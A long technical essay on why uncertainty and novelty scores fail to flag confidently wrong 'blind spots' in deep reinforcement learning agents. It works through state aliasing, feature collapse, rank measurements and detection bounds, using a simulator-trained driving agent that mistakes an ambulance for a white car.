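# Why uncertainty and novelty signals miss confidently wrong blind spots in deep reinforcement learning

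## What a blind spot is and what uncertainty is supposed to signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Trial and error with a real car is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train the agent in a simulator before putting it on the road. A blind spot is a type of error that comes from differences between the simulator and the real road.

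*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard example, in which an agent learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the trained agent meets an ambulance and confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. The longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), compares the ambulance with a big white car. The two are identical in the agent's representation of the scene, so the agent does the same thing beside both. More training in the same simulator would not help, because the agent would still never encounter an ambulance.

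The state is the full condition of the world at one moment, including, in this example, whether the white vehicle behind is an ambulance. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives. The policy (π) is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. In a deep network, the first layers form an encoder, which turns a raw observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the learned representation, or features (φ). The remaining layers compute the action from only those numbers.

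### The formal definition

The definition needs a judge. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call it the oracle: a person, or a system with better sensors, that has access to the true state and can rate the agent's action there. Its rating A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. Let O be the fixed map from real states to the agent's observations. Then an observation o is a blind spot, B(o) = 1, if

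there is at least one real state s with O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

For the driving agent, o is "big white vehicle close behind" and π(o) is "keep driving". Two real states produce o. If the vehicle is an ordinary car, driving on is acceptable and A is 0, but if it is an ambulance, driving on is unacceptable and A is 1. One unacceptable case is enough to make o a blind spot.

Because the definition requires only one dangerous state, a single ambulance makes the observation a blind spot, even if the agent has passed a thousand white cars without incident. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that one "unacceptable" label from the oracle therefore proves that an observation is a blind spot, while any number of "acceptable" labels cannot rule one out, since another state behind the same observation may still be dangerous. The definition also makes the blind spot a property of the observation rather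 than of the ambulance. Even an agent with a perfect list of its blind spots could not tell the ambulance from other big white vehicles, so it would have to be careful beside all of them.

Merging two situations creates a blind spot only when they require different actions. Giving red cars and blue cars the same features does no harm, because the same action suits both. Reward is a poor guide to which situations require different actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which calls such merging "state aliasing", warns that a feature irrelevant to reward may still be relevant to safety.

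The definition also leaves open how strict the oracle is. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, the oracle accepts an action if its value is within some margin of the best available action's value. The same agent has many blind spots if the oracle accepts only the best action, and few if it rejects only serious mistakes.

Deep networks require one change to this definition. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested agents that received short, hand-made lists of numbers, so the observation and the representation were the same. A deep agent receives an image in which the ambulance's markings may be visible, but its encoder may then drop them. Since the action depends only on the features, we can replace the observation o with the feature vector φ and call φ a blind spot if the action computed from it is unacceptable in some real state that leads to it. These features are learned, however, and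 Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody can specify such a representation in advance.

### Uncertainty, novelty and distribution

Most attempts to have an agent flag its own blind spots use either the agent's uncertainty or the novelty of its input.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More information can remove only epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two cases where a person may give even odds. Before a coin flip, studying the coin won't tell you which side will come up. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

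The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model receives as input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when a model has only one feature, so the label in the overlap looks random. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the randomness. In the ambulance example, suppose an agent trains on real roads with features that don't distinguish ambulances from white cars, and one in five hundred big white vehicles is an ambulance. Driving on would then appear to carry a small chance of a bad result. That is aleatoric uncertainty, although a camera that picked up the flashing light would have resolved it. The agent from the simulator doesn't get even this weak sign of risk, because driving on beside a big white vehicle went well every time in its training data.

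*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty is not, as textbooks often define it, simply the part that more data removes. In Young's construction, a hidden fair bit J decides the label at a point X = 1, but every training example is at X = 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. A single example at X = 1 would remove the one bit of doubt about the label there, while a million more at X = 0 would not reduce it at all. Whether more data helps therefore depends on which data it is, and more simulator data is the wrong kind for the driving agent. The ambulance is the harder case because X = 1 is visibly different from X = 0, so a simple check on the input would show that it is unlike the training data, but the merged ambulance has no such difference to detect.

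Novelty is a property of the input, not of the prediction. A novelty score should be high for inputs unlike those in training. For example, a driving agent that has encountered only cars should assign a high score to a giraffe in the road. In statistical terms, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Not every such shift matters. The paper distinguishes shifts that don't change the correct answer, such as from handwritten to typed characters, from shifts that introduce something the model has no correct answer for.

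For a reinforcement learning agent, novelty can occur in transitions as well as in individual observations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for novelty detectors, includes both. In an unusual transition, each frame may look ordinary while the vehicle responds to the controls in a way it never did in training. The agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, whereas an image classifier's predictions don't affect its next input.

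Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to perfect separation (*LxCIM*, 2025). Suppose three anomalous cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two normal cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The anomalous case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The AUROC depends on which anomalies the tester chose. A detector could have an AUROC close to 1 on giraffes and 0.5 on ambulances, and a test set full of giraffes would not reveal the failure on ambulances.

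### Slowing down and asking for help

An agent will never encounter every situation in training. The hope is that an uncertainty estimate will rise whenever the agent faces a situation it can't handle, so that it can slow down, stop, or hand over to a person.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built an early and clear version for a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. A network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls, and outputs a score f for how likely a collision is. By training several copies on resampled data, and by randomly switching off units (dropout), Kahn and colleagues obtain a spread of values for f instead of one. They then compute a cautious collision probability,

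P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where L squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets the degree of caution. The cost of a collision grows with the square of the speed. If the copies disagree, P goes up, fast driving becomes expensive, and the robot slows down. If they agree that the way is clear, it speeds up. The robots had substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training than with methods that ignored uncertainty.

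Kahn and colleagues also explain why they did not train a second network to recognise unsafe situations. Such a network might wrongly classify a completely novel input as safe, whereas the copies' predictions would be more likely to differ. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to inputs that are novel to the networks. A situation is not novel to them if their features have already merged it with a familiar one.

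Later work keeps the same plan but varies the signal or the response. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) presents a pedestrian-avoidance policy that "knows what it does not know". *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Mittag and colleagues list the possible responses as deferring, intervening, or reverting to a safe controller. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) aims to have robots that learn from human demonstrations warn of failure early enough for someone to step in.

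### The claim and what stands behind it

In their 2020 journal article on blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues grant that uncertainty estimates, including those of Kahn and colleagues, help an agent avoid errors, but argue that they are misleading when the agent's representation of the world is limited. The agent then makes mistakes while highly confident. They argue that outlier detection has a similar problem, because a detector needs features that distinguish outliers from normal cases, and those features are missing in a blind spot. They add that blind spots are whole regions where the training environment doesn't match the real one, rather than isolated cases.

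Both passages come from the article's review of earlier work, and they are arguments rather than experimental results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues never ran an ensemble or a novelty detector. They compared their own method, which learns where the blind spots are from an oracle's labels, with two cruder ways of handling the same labels. Their test worlds were also very favourable to the claim. In one of them, a version of the game Catcher, the agent receives only three numbers: the horizontal position of its paddle and the two coordinates of a falling fruit. In the altered game, some of the fruit is bad and the agent should move away from it, but the agent can't tell good fruit from bad using these numbers.

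A network that takes camera images will rarely produce exactly the same feature vector for an ambulance and a white car. A "limited representation" can therefore mean two different things. The distinguishing information may be absent from what the detector receives, as in Catcher, or it may be present but change the score too little to trigger an alarm, which I call an under-weighted difference. The 2020 claim is close to self-evident when the information is absent, but it needs evidence when the difference is under-weighted. A better score can make an under-weighted difference detectable, but it can't recover information the detector never receives.

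### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong

An input can be unfamiliar, a prediction can be uncertain, and an action can be wrong, and any of these can occur without the others. Much of the confusion about warning signals comes from treating these three properties as one. Li and colleagues make this point about detectors for image classifiers. Some detectors measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the model is unsure which label to assign, but neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends assuming that a model's uncertainty is separate from its performance, and checking predictions against something outside the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two photographs that a well-regarded image classifier got wrong while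 reporting 83 and 88 per cent certainty.

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Uncertain? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone about to crash in a building unlike any in its training (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the estimate works | Yes |
| A robot in a new scene that its policy handles well (Römer and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| A robot in the middle of a successful run, after learning from varied demonstrations (Römer and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
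| A cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane that shares some telling feature with one of them (Li and colleagues) | Yes, as an image | No | Yes |
| The driving agent beside a big white car | No | No | No |
| The driving agent beside an ambulance (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | No, once encoded | No | Yes |

The signals were made for cases like the drone. The two robots are false alarms, which Römer and colleagues avoid by raising an alarm only when both the input is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. That suits their purpose, but requiring both signals can only remove alarms that one would have raised alone, so the rule still misses the ambulance, where both are low.

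A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence would miss the airplane, though one that compares whole images might still catch it. The last two rows are harder because they differ only in the final column, which the agent cannot observe. Lowering the alarm threshold far enough to catch the ambulance would therefore also set off the alarm for every big white car.

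## How an agent comes to treat different situations as the same

Several steps lie between an ambulance on the road and the agent's choice of action. Whatever distinguishes the ambulance from a big white car can disappear at any of them:

- The sensor or simulator never supplies it. The camera is too coarse to show the markings, or the simulator contains no marked vehicles.
- The input holds too little history. The light flashed two seconds ago, in a frame the agent no longer has.
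- The encoder discards it, because the markings never helped to predict reward.
- The training data never varied it, or varied it only together with something else.

A later step can't restore what an earlier one dropped. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, write this as a chain of inequalities,

H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ …,

where H is entropy (roughly, how much information a variable carries), x is the input, and z₀, z₁ and so on are the outputs of successive layers. Each layer computes its output only from the layer before, so it can pass information on or lose it, but can't add any. The inequalities leave open which information goes. A layer might keep the flashing light and lose the texture of the clouds, or the reverse.

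### Sensors and memory

In the early 1990s, Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard named the sensor problem perceptual aliasing. Their simulated robot moved blocks and perceived only the few it was attending to, so different arrangements of the pile could produce the same internal description. According to *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026), in 1992 Chrisman studied identical percepts that require different responses, and in 1994 McCallum built a memory that let an agent tell such states apart. Whitehead and Ballard's robot encountered both of the merged situations during training, so the merging disturbed its learning, whereas the driving agent never encountered an ambulance and learned smoothly.

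Memory helps only if it reaches back far enough. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built tasks in which the missing information lies entirely in the past. A hidden machine updates its state after each symbol. The agent picks about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. An agent that receives only a fixed window of recent symbols can't determine the parity once the sequence outgrows the window, because a single 1 before the window reverses the answer.

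Allchin first trained networks directly on the true state to test what each could represent. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the whole sequence, identified the state perfectly even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A network with a fixed window did no better than chance on the longer sequences.

A network that can represent the difference between two states may still not learn it from reward. Allchin trained the recurrent network by reinforcement learning and then applied a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the hidden state from the network's features. On parity, when the network had been trained directly on the state, the probe's accuracy was about 46 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common state. After training with A2C, a basic reinforcement-learning method, this margin was 1 or 2 points, and with PPO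 (proximal policy optimisation), a stronger and widely used method, it was 13 to 20. Allchin also tested 103 new machines in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same successor, and the agents failed the probe on 86 of them.

Most of those failures came with low reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without knowledge of the state. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from tasks where reward depends on the hidden state. The driving agent can earn full reward in its simulator without having learned anything about ambulances, so its reward gives no warning.

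### When merging is the right thing to do

Treating different states as one is often good practice. A state abstraction is a rule that maps many states onto fewer, so that whatever the agent learns in one state carries over to the others in its group. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised these rules into a single theory. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning task.) They distinguished five kinds of rule by what the merged states must have in common. From strictest to loosest, these are:

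1. the same rewards and transitions;
2. the same action values under every policy;
3. the same action values under the best policy;
4. the same best action, with the same value;
5. the same best action, whatever its value.

Walsh, Li and Littman restate the main result in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If an agent plans with any of the first four abstractions, the policy it finds is also optimal in the original task. Merging states based on the best action alone can lead to a worse policy.

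Suppose a simulator draws ambulances but treats them like any other vehicle, with no rule about giving way to them. The agent can drive on or pull over. The table gives invented values for the total reward the agent can expect after each action in four states.

| State | Simulator: drive on | Simulator: pull over | Real road: drive on | Real road: pull over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ahead, white car behind | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
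| Clear ahead, ambulance behind | 10 | 6 | **−40** | 6 |
| Blocked ahead, white car behind | −50 | 4 | −50 | 4 |
| Blocked ahead, ambulance behind | −50 | 4 | −50 | 4 |

In the simulator, the type of vehicle behind does not affect any value. An encoder that ignores it reduces four states to two, and the best policy for those two (drive on if the road is clear, pull over if it is blocked) earns as much as the best policy for all four. On the real road, one of the eight values changes. When the road is clear and an ambulance is behind, the agent still drives on and gets −40, although pulling over would have earned 6. Merging the two blocked-road states remains harmless, because pulling over is right in both.

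A better value estimate for the merged state would not solve this. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves that when two situations have the same representation, any function computed from that representation is wrong in at least one of them by at least half the distance between the two correct answers. Here, the values of driving on are 10 and −40, which are 50 apart, so any estimate is off by at least 25 in at least one of the two situations.

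Training usually minimises the average squared error, so the agent's estimate depends on how common ambulances are, and they are too rare for it to settle at −15, which would split the error evenly. If the agent now trains on real roads, with the earlier ratio of one ambulance in five hundred such vehicles, its best estimate for driving on is 9.9. That is wrong by 0.1 for white cars and by 49.9 for ambulances. Since 9.9 is still more than 6, the agent keeps driving. With merged features, it would start pulling over only if more than 8 per cent of the vehicles were ambulances. Merging leaves an average squared error of about 5, which creates some training pressure to separate the two, but only if the training data include real ambulances.

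Outside small examples, states rarely have exactly equal values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, extended the theory to states whose optimal values are similar, and found that behaviour stays close to optimal when such states are grouped together. Like the exact results, this holds for the task the values came from.

Walsh and colleagues studied how an agent can transfer an abstraction to a new task. Their algorithm solves a sample of source tasks and keeps every feature that any of them needs. In a small grid world with four features (two coordinates, a colour and a counter), the rule that preserves all optimal action values kept both coordinates and the colour. The rule that preserves only the best action kept a single coordinate, and planning with that alone gave a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues warn that the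 selected features may be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the new task is rare. Driving on a road with an ambulance on it is an example of a rare task.

### Feature collapse

Research on uncertainty estimation in image classifiers found the same problem. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term feature collapse for when an encoder maps out-of-distribution inputs onto the features of training inputs. The paper's example has two input features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise, so the best classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats the input (1, 1000) as an ordinary positive case, even though that input is a thousand standard deviations from anything in training.

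Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ represents. The classifier is right to ignore x₂ if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, but should flag a value of 1000 if it is a medical measurement. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these cases. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an encoder to stay sensitive to everything can make accurate classification harder.

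Some training objectives go further and actively reward collapse. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, analyse deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a learned encoder. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on similarity to the training points and becomes less certain further away from them, so it ought to be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Training maximises the log likelihood of the labels y, which, apart from a constant, is

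−½ log |K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

K holds the feature-based similarity between every pair of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise. The second term measures how well the model fits the labels. Because the model can adjust the overall scale of K, this term equals −N/2 for N training points whenever training reaches an optimum. Further gains have to come from the first term, which grows as the determinant |K + σ²I| shrinks.

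Moving features closer together shrinks the determinant. For two inputs with similarity k and no noise, the determinant equals 1 − k², which is 0.75 at k = 0.5 and about 0.02 at k = 0.99. As k approaches 1, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective rises without limit. The encoder can therefore raise the objective just by moving training points closer together.

The proof covers only the training points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that unfamiliar inputs end up among them. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained encoder mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated region landed on top of one of the classes. They then trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could pick out photographs of house numbers. One deep kernel model with an unconstrained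 encoder classified 93.6 per cent of the familiar images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. With an encoder designed to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. A second unconstrained model scored 0.876, which suggests that collapse is a matter of degree. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues likewise found in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped in the features of two older architectures, but not in those of an encoder designed to prevent collapse.

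This proof doesn't apply to the driving agent, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use the deep kernel objective. The simpler argument about x₂ still applies, because the agent can ignore an input that is irrelevant to reward and perform just as well.

### Differences that training never isolated

In the x₂ example, the irrelevant feature varied during training. If a feature never varies, how the network treats it is partly accidental. For example, an "ambulance light" input would equal zero throughout training in a simulator without ambulances. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on this channel receive no updates and stay at their random starting values, unless some other term in training shrinks them. When the light first comes on, it changes the features by an arbitrary amount. The features still carry the information, but the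 later layers haven't been trained to use it, so the network can under-weight the difference. The effect is less clear with camera images, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and filters shaped by cars and road signs will respond in some way to an ambulance's stripes.

Two features of the input can also always vary together in training. Suppose every ambulance in the simulator is yellow and no other vehicle is. Colour alone then predicts when to pull over, so the encoder can discard the markings and the light. If it does, a white ambulance on a real road gets the same features as a white car. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, give this as a general cause of feature collapse, because a network that exploits a spurious correlation can do better on its training data while discarding much of its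 input. The best-known case in reinforcement learning is an agent in the game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was in training, and ignored the coin.

### Measuring collapse in deep reinforcement learning

Most measurements of merging in deep reinforcement learning use the rank of the features. Researchers record the feature vectors for a large batch of states and stack them as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix measure how strongly the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is roughly the number of directions that matter.

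Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest number of singular values whose sum is at least 99 per cent of the total. They studied value-based methods, including the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. When they trained agents on fixed datasets of Atari games, the effective rank of the 512-dimensional features fell after an initial learning period, often to between 20 and 100. Four times as much data did not prevent the fall, and more gradient updates made it worse. Performance generally declined along with the rank.

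Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse in rank to bootstrapping, in which the network trains towards targets computed from its own earlier estimates. When they used the returns the agent actually received as targets instead, the rank did not collapse. But *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) concludes from experiments on three sets of tasks that bootstrapping alone can't explain the collapse. It also finds that other factors can confound the link between rank and performance, and that studying the link under simplistic assumptions could be "highly misleading".

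In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested whether agents lose the ability to learn new distinctions. They took copies of Atari agents saved at different points in training and trained each for 50,000 steps to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies were modestly worse at this in most games. They also measured feature rank on 5,000 states, with three runs for each combination of agent and game. Rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. State abstraction may explain this, since an agent that almost never finds a reward has nearly the same value in every state and little reason to keep any states apart. High rank appeared necessary for progress but not sufficient. In a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent began to learn only after its features had recovered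 from collapse.

Rank can also decline in PPO agents. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot bodies. They tested each body with two types of network unit and ran every setting five times. Rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. In the worst cases, every unit in the feature layer went dead, and the agent produced the same, nearly uniform distribution over actions in every state.

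That is the most extreme form of aliasing, but it differs from a confident blind spot because an agent that acts almost at random everywhere fails visibly and has high uncertainty. The driving agent is competent and confident, and its features may have a healthy rank. Moalla and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish low rank that helps generalisation from extremely low rank that causes aliasing, though in their Atari results the trouble seemed to start at single-digit ranks.

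*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) finds the same progressive loss of rank in PQN, a more recent value-based agent, and prevents it with an extra training term that spreads the features evenly in all directions. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing \|Q\| Is Not* (2026) covers 234 runs of soft actor-critic, a method for continuous control. In 204 of them, the value network's rank was highest before it had learned anything, so part of any measured fall in rank may just reflect the network's weights moving away from their random starting values.

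### From rank to particular pairs

Two states can lie in the same small subspace and still have different features, so low rank does not necessarily mean "aliasing", the term Kumar and colleagues use for it. If a thousand states have features equal to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 times a single vector, the rank is 1, yet no two states have the same features. An encoder could also use all 512 dimensions for lanes, pedestrians and traffic lights and still give an ambulance exactly the same features as a white car. The measured rank also depends on which states are used to compute it. Kumar and colleagues used training data, and Moalla and colleagues used the agent's own play. For an agent trained in a simulator without ambulances, neither batch would contain one.

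Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared specific pairs of states instead. They trained DQN and PPO on the same maze, using networks that were identical up to the output layers, and measured the cosine similarity between the features of each pair. Both agents solved the maze. DQN gave similar features to states in mirror-image positions, which have the same value. PPO gave similar features to states with the same best action, much like the loosest of the five abstractions. Only 5 per cent of the pairs with the same best action were also mirror images, so the two agents grouped states differently. A third method, which learns values like DQN but collects its data like PPO, grouped states as DQN did. The training objective therefore seems to determine which states an agent groups together, and a DQN agent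 and a PPO agent could have different blind spots after training on the same task.

DQN solved the maze even though about 38 per cent of the mirror-image pairs require different actions. Its features for those pairs must therefore have differed enough for the output layer to choose correctly, despite the high average similarity.

A probe like Allchin's tests a pair more directly. An engineer could freeze the driving agent's encoder, collect images of ambulances and white cars, and train a small classifier to tell them apart from the encoder's features. If the classifier succeeds, the features still contain the distinction and the agent isn't using it. If it fails, the distinction may be gone, or the classifier may be too simple to find it. The result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes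 judging features by how well they predict the reward in a state and an expert's action there. In the four-state simulator, merged features would pass both tests, because neither the reward nor the expert's action depends on the ambulance. To find the problem, the engineer would have to think of testing for ambulances specifically.

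## Why a score built on the agent's own features cannot separate merged states

Unlike a probe for ambulances, an uncertainty or novelty score is supposed to work without anyone naming the danger in advance. Many of these scores take only the agent's features φ as input, or quantities the network computes from φ. If two states have identical features, no such score can separate them. If the features are nearly identical, a score's ability to separate the states is still limited.

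### Equal features, equal scores

Let s be a state with a white car close behind and s′ the same state with an ambulance there instead, and suppose that φ(s) = φ(s′). Let g be any score that depends on the state only through its features. A function has one output for each input, so

g(φ(s)) = g(φ(s′)).

At any threshold, the alarm therefore goes off for both vehicles or for neither.

This holds for any g, whether it is the entropy of the action probabilities, the distance to the nearest training example, or a large network trained for the purpose. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a classifier's logits, the raw outputs from which it computes probabilities. Logits are a function of the last layer of features, so a score based on them can't recover information missing from those features. Mukhoti and colleagues apply it to distances. If an unfamiliar input has exactly the same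 features as a familiar one, each class centre is equally far from both inputs, and any density computed from those distances is also the same. Combining several such scores doesn't help, because the combination is still a function of φ.

Adding randomness after φ doesn't separate merged states either. When a method switches off random units in the later layers, both states get the same distribution of scores, so any difference between two scores is due to chance. Random changes inside the encoder could help, because each one produces a slightly different encoder, which may not merge the pair.

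### Nearly equal features

With camera images, exact equality is rare. Suppose instead that g has Lipschitz constant L, which means that its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. Then

|g(φ(s)) − g(φ(s′))| ≤ L × ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖.

If L is 2 and the two feature vectors are 0.01 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.02. If the scores of ordinary white cars vary by about 0.1, a difference of 0.02 won't trigger an alarm with a sensible threshold. Multiplying the score by 1,000 would raise L, but it would also multiply the ordinary variation by the same factor. A useful score would have to change sharply in the one direction that separates ambulances from cars and stay nearly constant in the others, and nobody can design such a score without knowing that direction.

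*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) tracked the distance between a recurrent network's internal states for two situations during training with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. In runs where the agent settled on a suboptimal policy, the distance quickly fell to 0. Encouraging the agent to explore more helped prevent this.

Some safety guarantees assume that similar inputs are safe to treat similarly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that, under certain conditions, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. One condition, local generalization, is that copying what the mentor did for a similar input x′ when the actual input is x changes the chance of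 avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖.

Suppose that driving on beside an ambulance lowers this chance by 0.5 and that the two inputs are 0.01 apart. L would then have to be at least 50. If the inputs are identical, the model cannot describe a mentor who sees the ambulance and responds to it, because it treats the mentor's action as a function of the input. The theorem is still sound, but Plaut and colleagues require only that some description of the situation satisfies the condition, and merged features do not satisfy it.

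### How good the best detector could be

A detector on the road will process many white cars and ambulances, each with slightly different features. Let P be the distribution of φ over white cars and Q its distribution over ambulances. The total variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of feature vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

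For a given threshold, let A be the set of feature vectors that trigger the alarm. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of ambulances that trigger it, is Q(A). The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of white cars that trigger it, is P(A). By the definition of d,

TPR − FPR ≤ d.

The AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. At a false-positive rate of u, the curve can be no higher than u + d, and never higher than 1. It reaches 1 at u = 1 − d at the earliest, so

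AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−d) (u + d) du + ∫_(1−d)^1 1 du = (1 − d²)/2 + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this bound to study detectors of machine-written text, but the bound applies to any detector. When d = 0, the limit is 0.5. When d = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, and a detector that raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of white cars can catch at most 11 per cent of ambulances.

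The best achievable AUROC can be lower than the bound. Suppose the features clearly mark one ambulance in ten and give the other nine the same distribution as white cars. Then d is 0.1, but even the best detector reaches an AUROC of only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The value of d also depends on which cases count as normal. Suppose every ambulance shares its features with big white cars, which make up 2 per cent of ordinary traffic. Then d is 0 if the normal cases are big white cars alone, but 0.98 if they are all ordinary traffic, because flagging every big white vehicle would catch all the ambulances and only 2 per cent of the rest. A detector could therefore achieve an AUROC of 0.99 without distinguishing a single ambulance from a big white car. It would first have to learn that big white vehicles are risky, and an agent that has met thousands of them without trouble has no evidence of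 that. Ramakrishnan and colleagues get that evidence from an oracle's labels, and assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent does have, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a related limit for scores that predict a model's error from its input. If the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, every statistic of those scores has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at detecting the change, however many inputs it pools. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two distributions can't move them further apart. In an experiment with 10,000 corrupted photographs, pooling the scores gave an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUROC was 0.500.

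If d is small but not zero, repeated observations can help. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the distance between two distributions of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. If d = 0.1 for one sample, ten independent samples could raise it to at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which would raise the limit on the AUROC to about 0.94. Ten video frames of the same ambulance are far from independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. Repeated observations don't help if whole sequences of features have the same distribution for both vehicles.

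### A thousand good outcomes

The driving agent's two scores are equally low, which is a bigger problem than if they were equally high. A simple Bayesian estimate shows why they are low.

Suppose the agent drove on beside a big white vehicle 1,000 times in the simulator, and the outcome was acceptable every time. Let p be the probability that driving on is acceptable when the agent observes these features. With a uniform prior on p, the posterior after these 1,000 outcomes is Beta(1001, 1). Its mean is 1001/1002, or about 0.999, and its standard deviation is about 0.001, so very little epistemic uncertainty about p remains.

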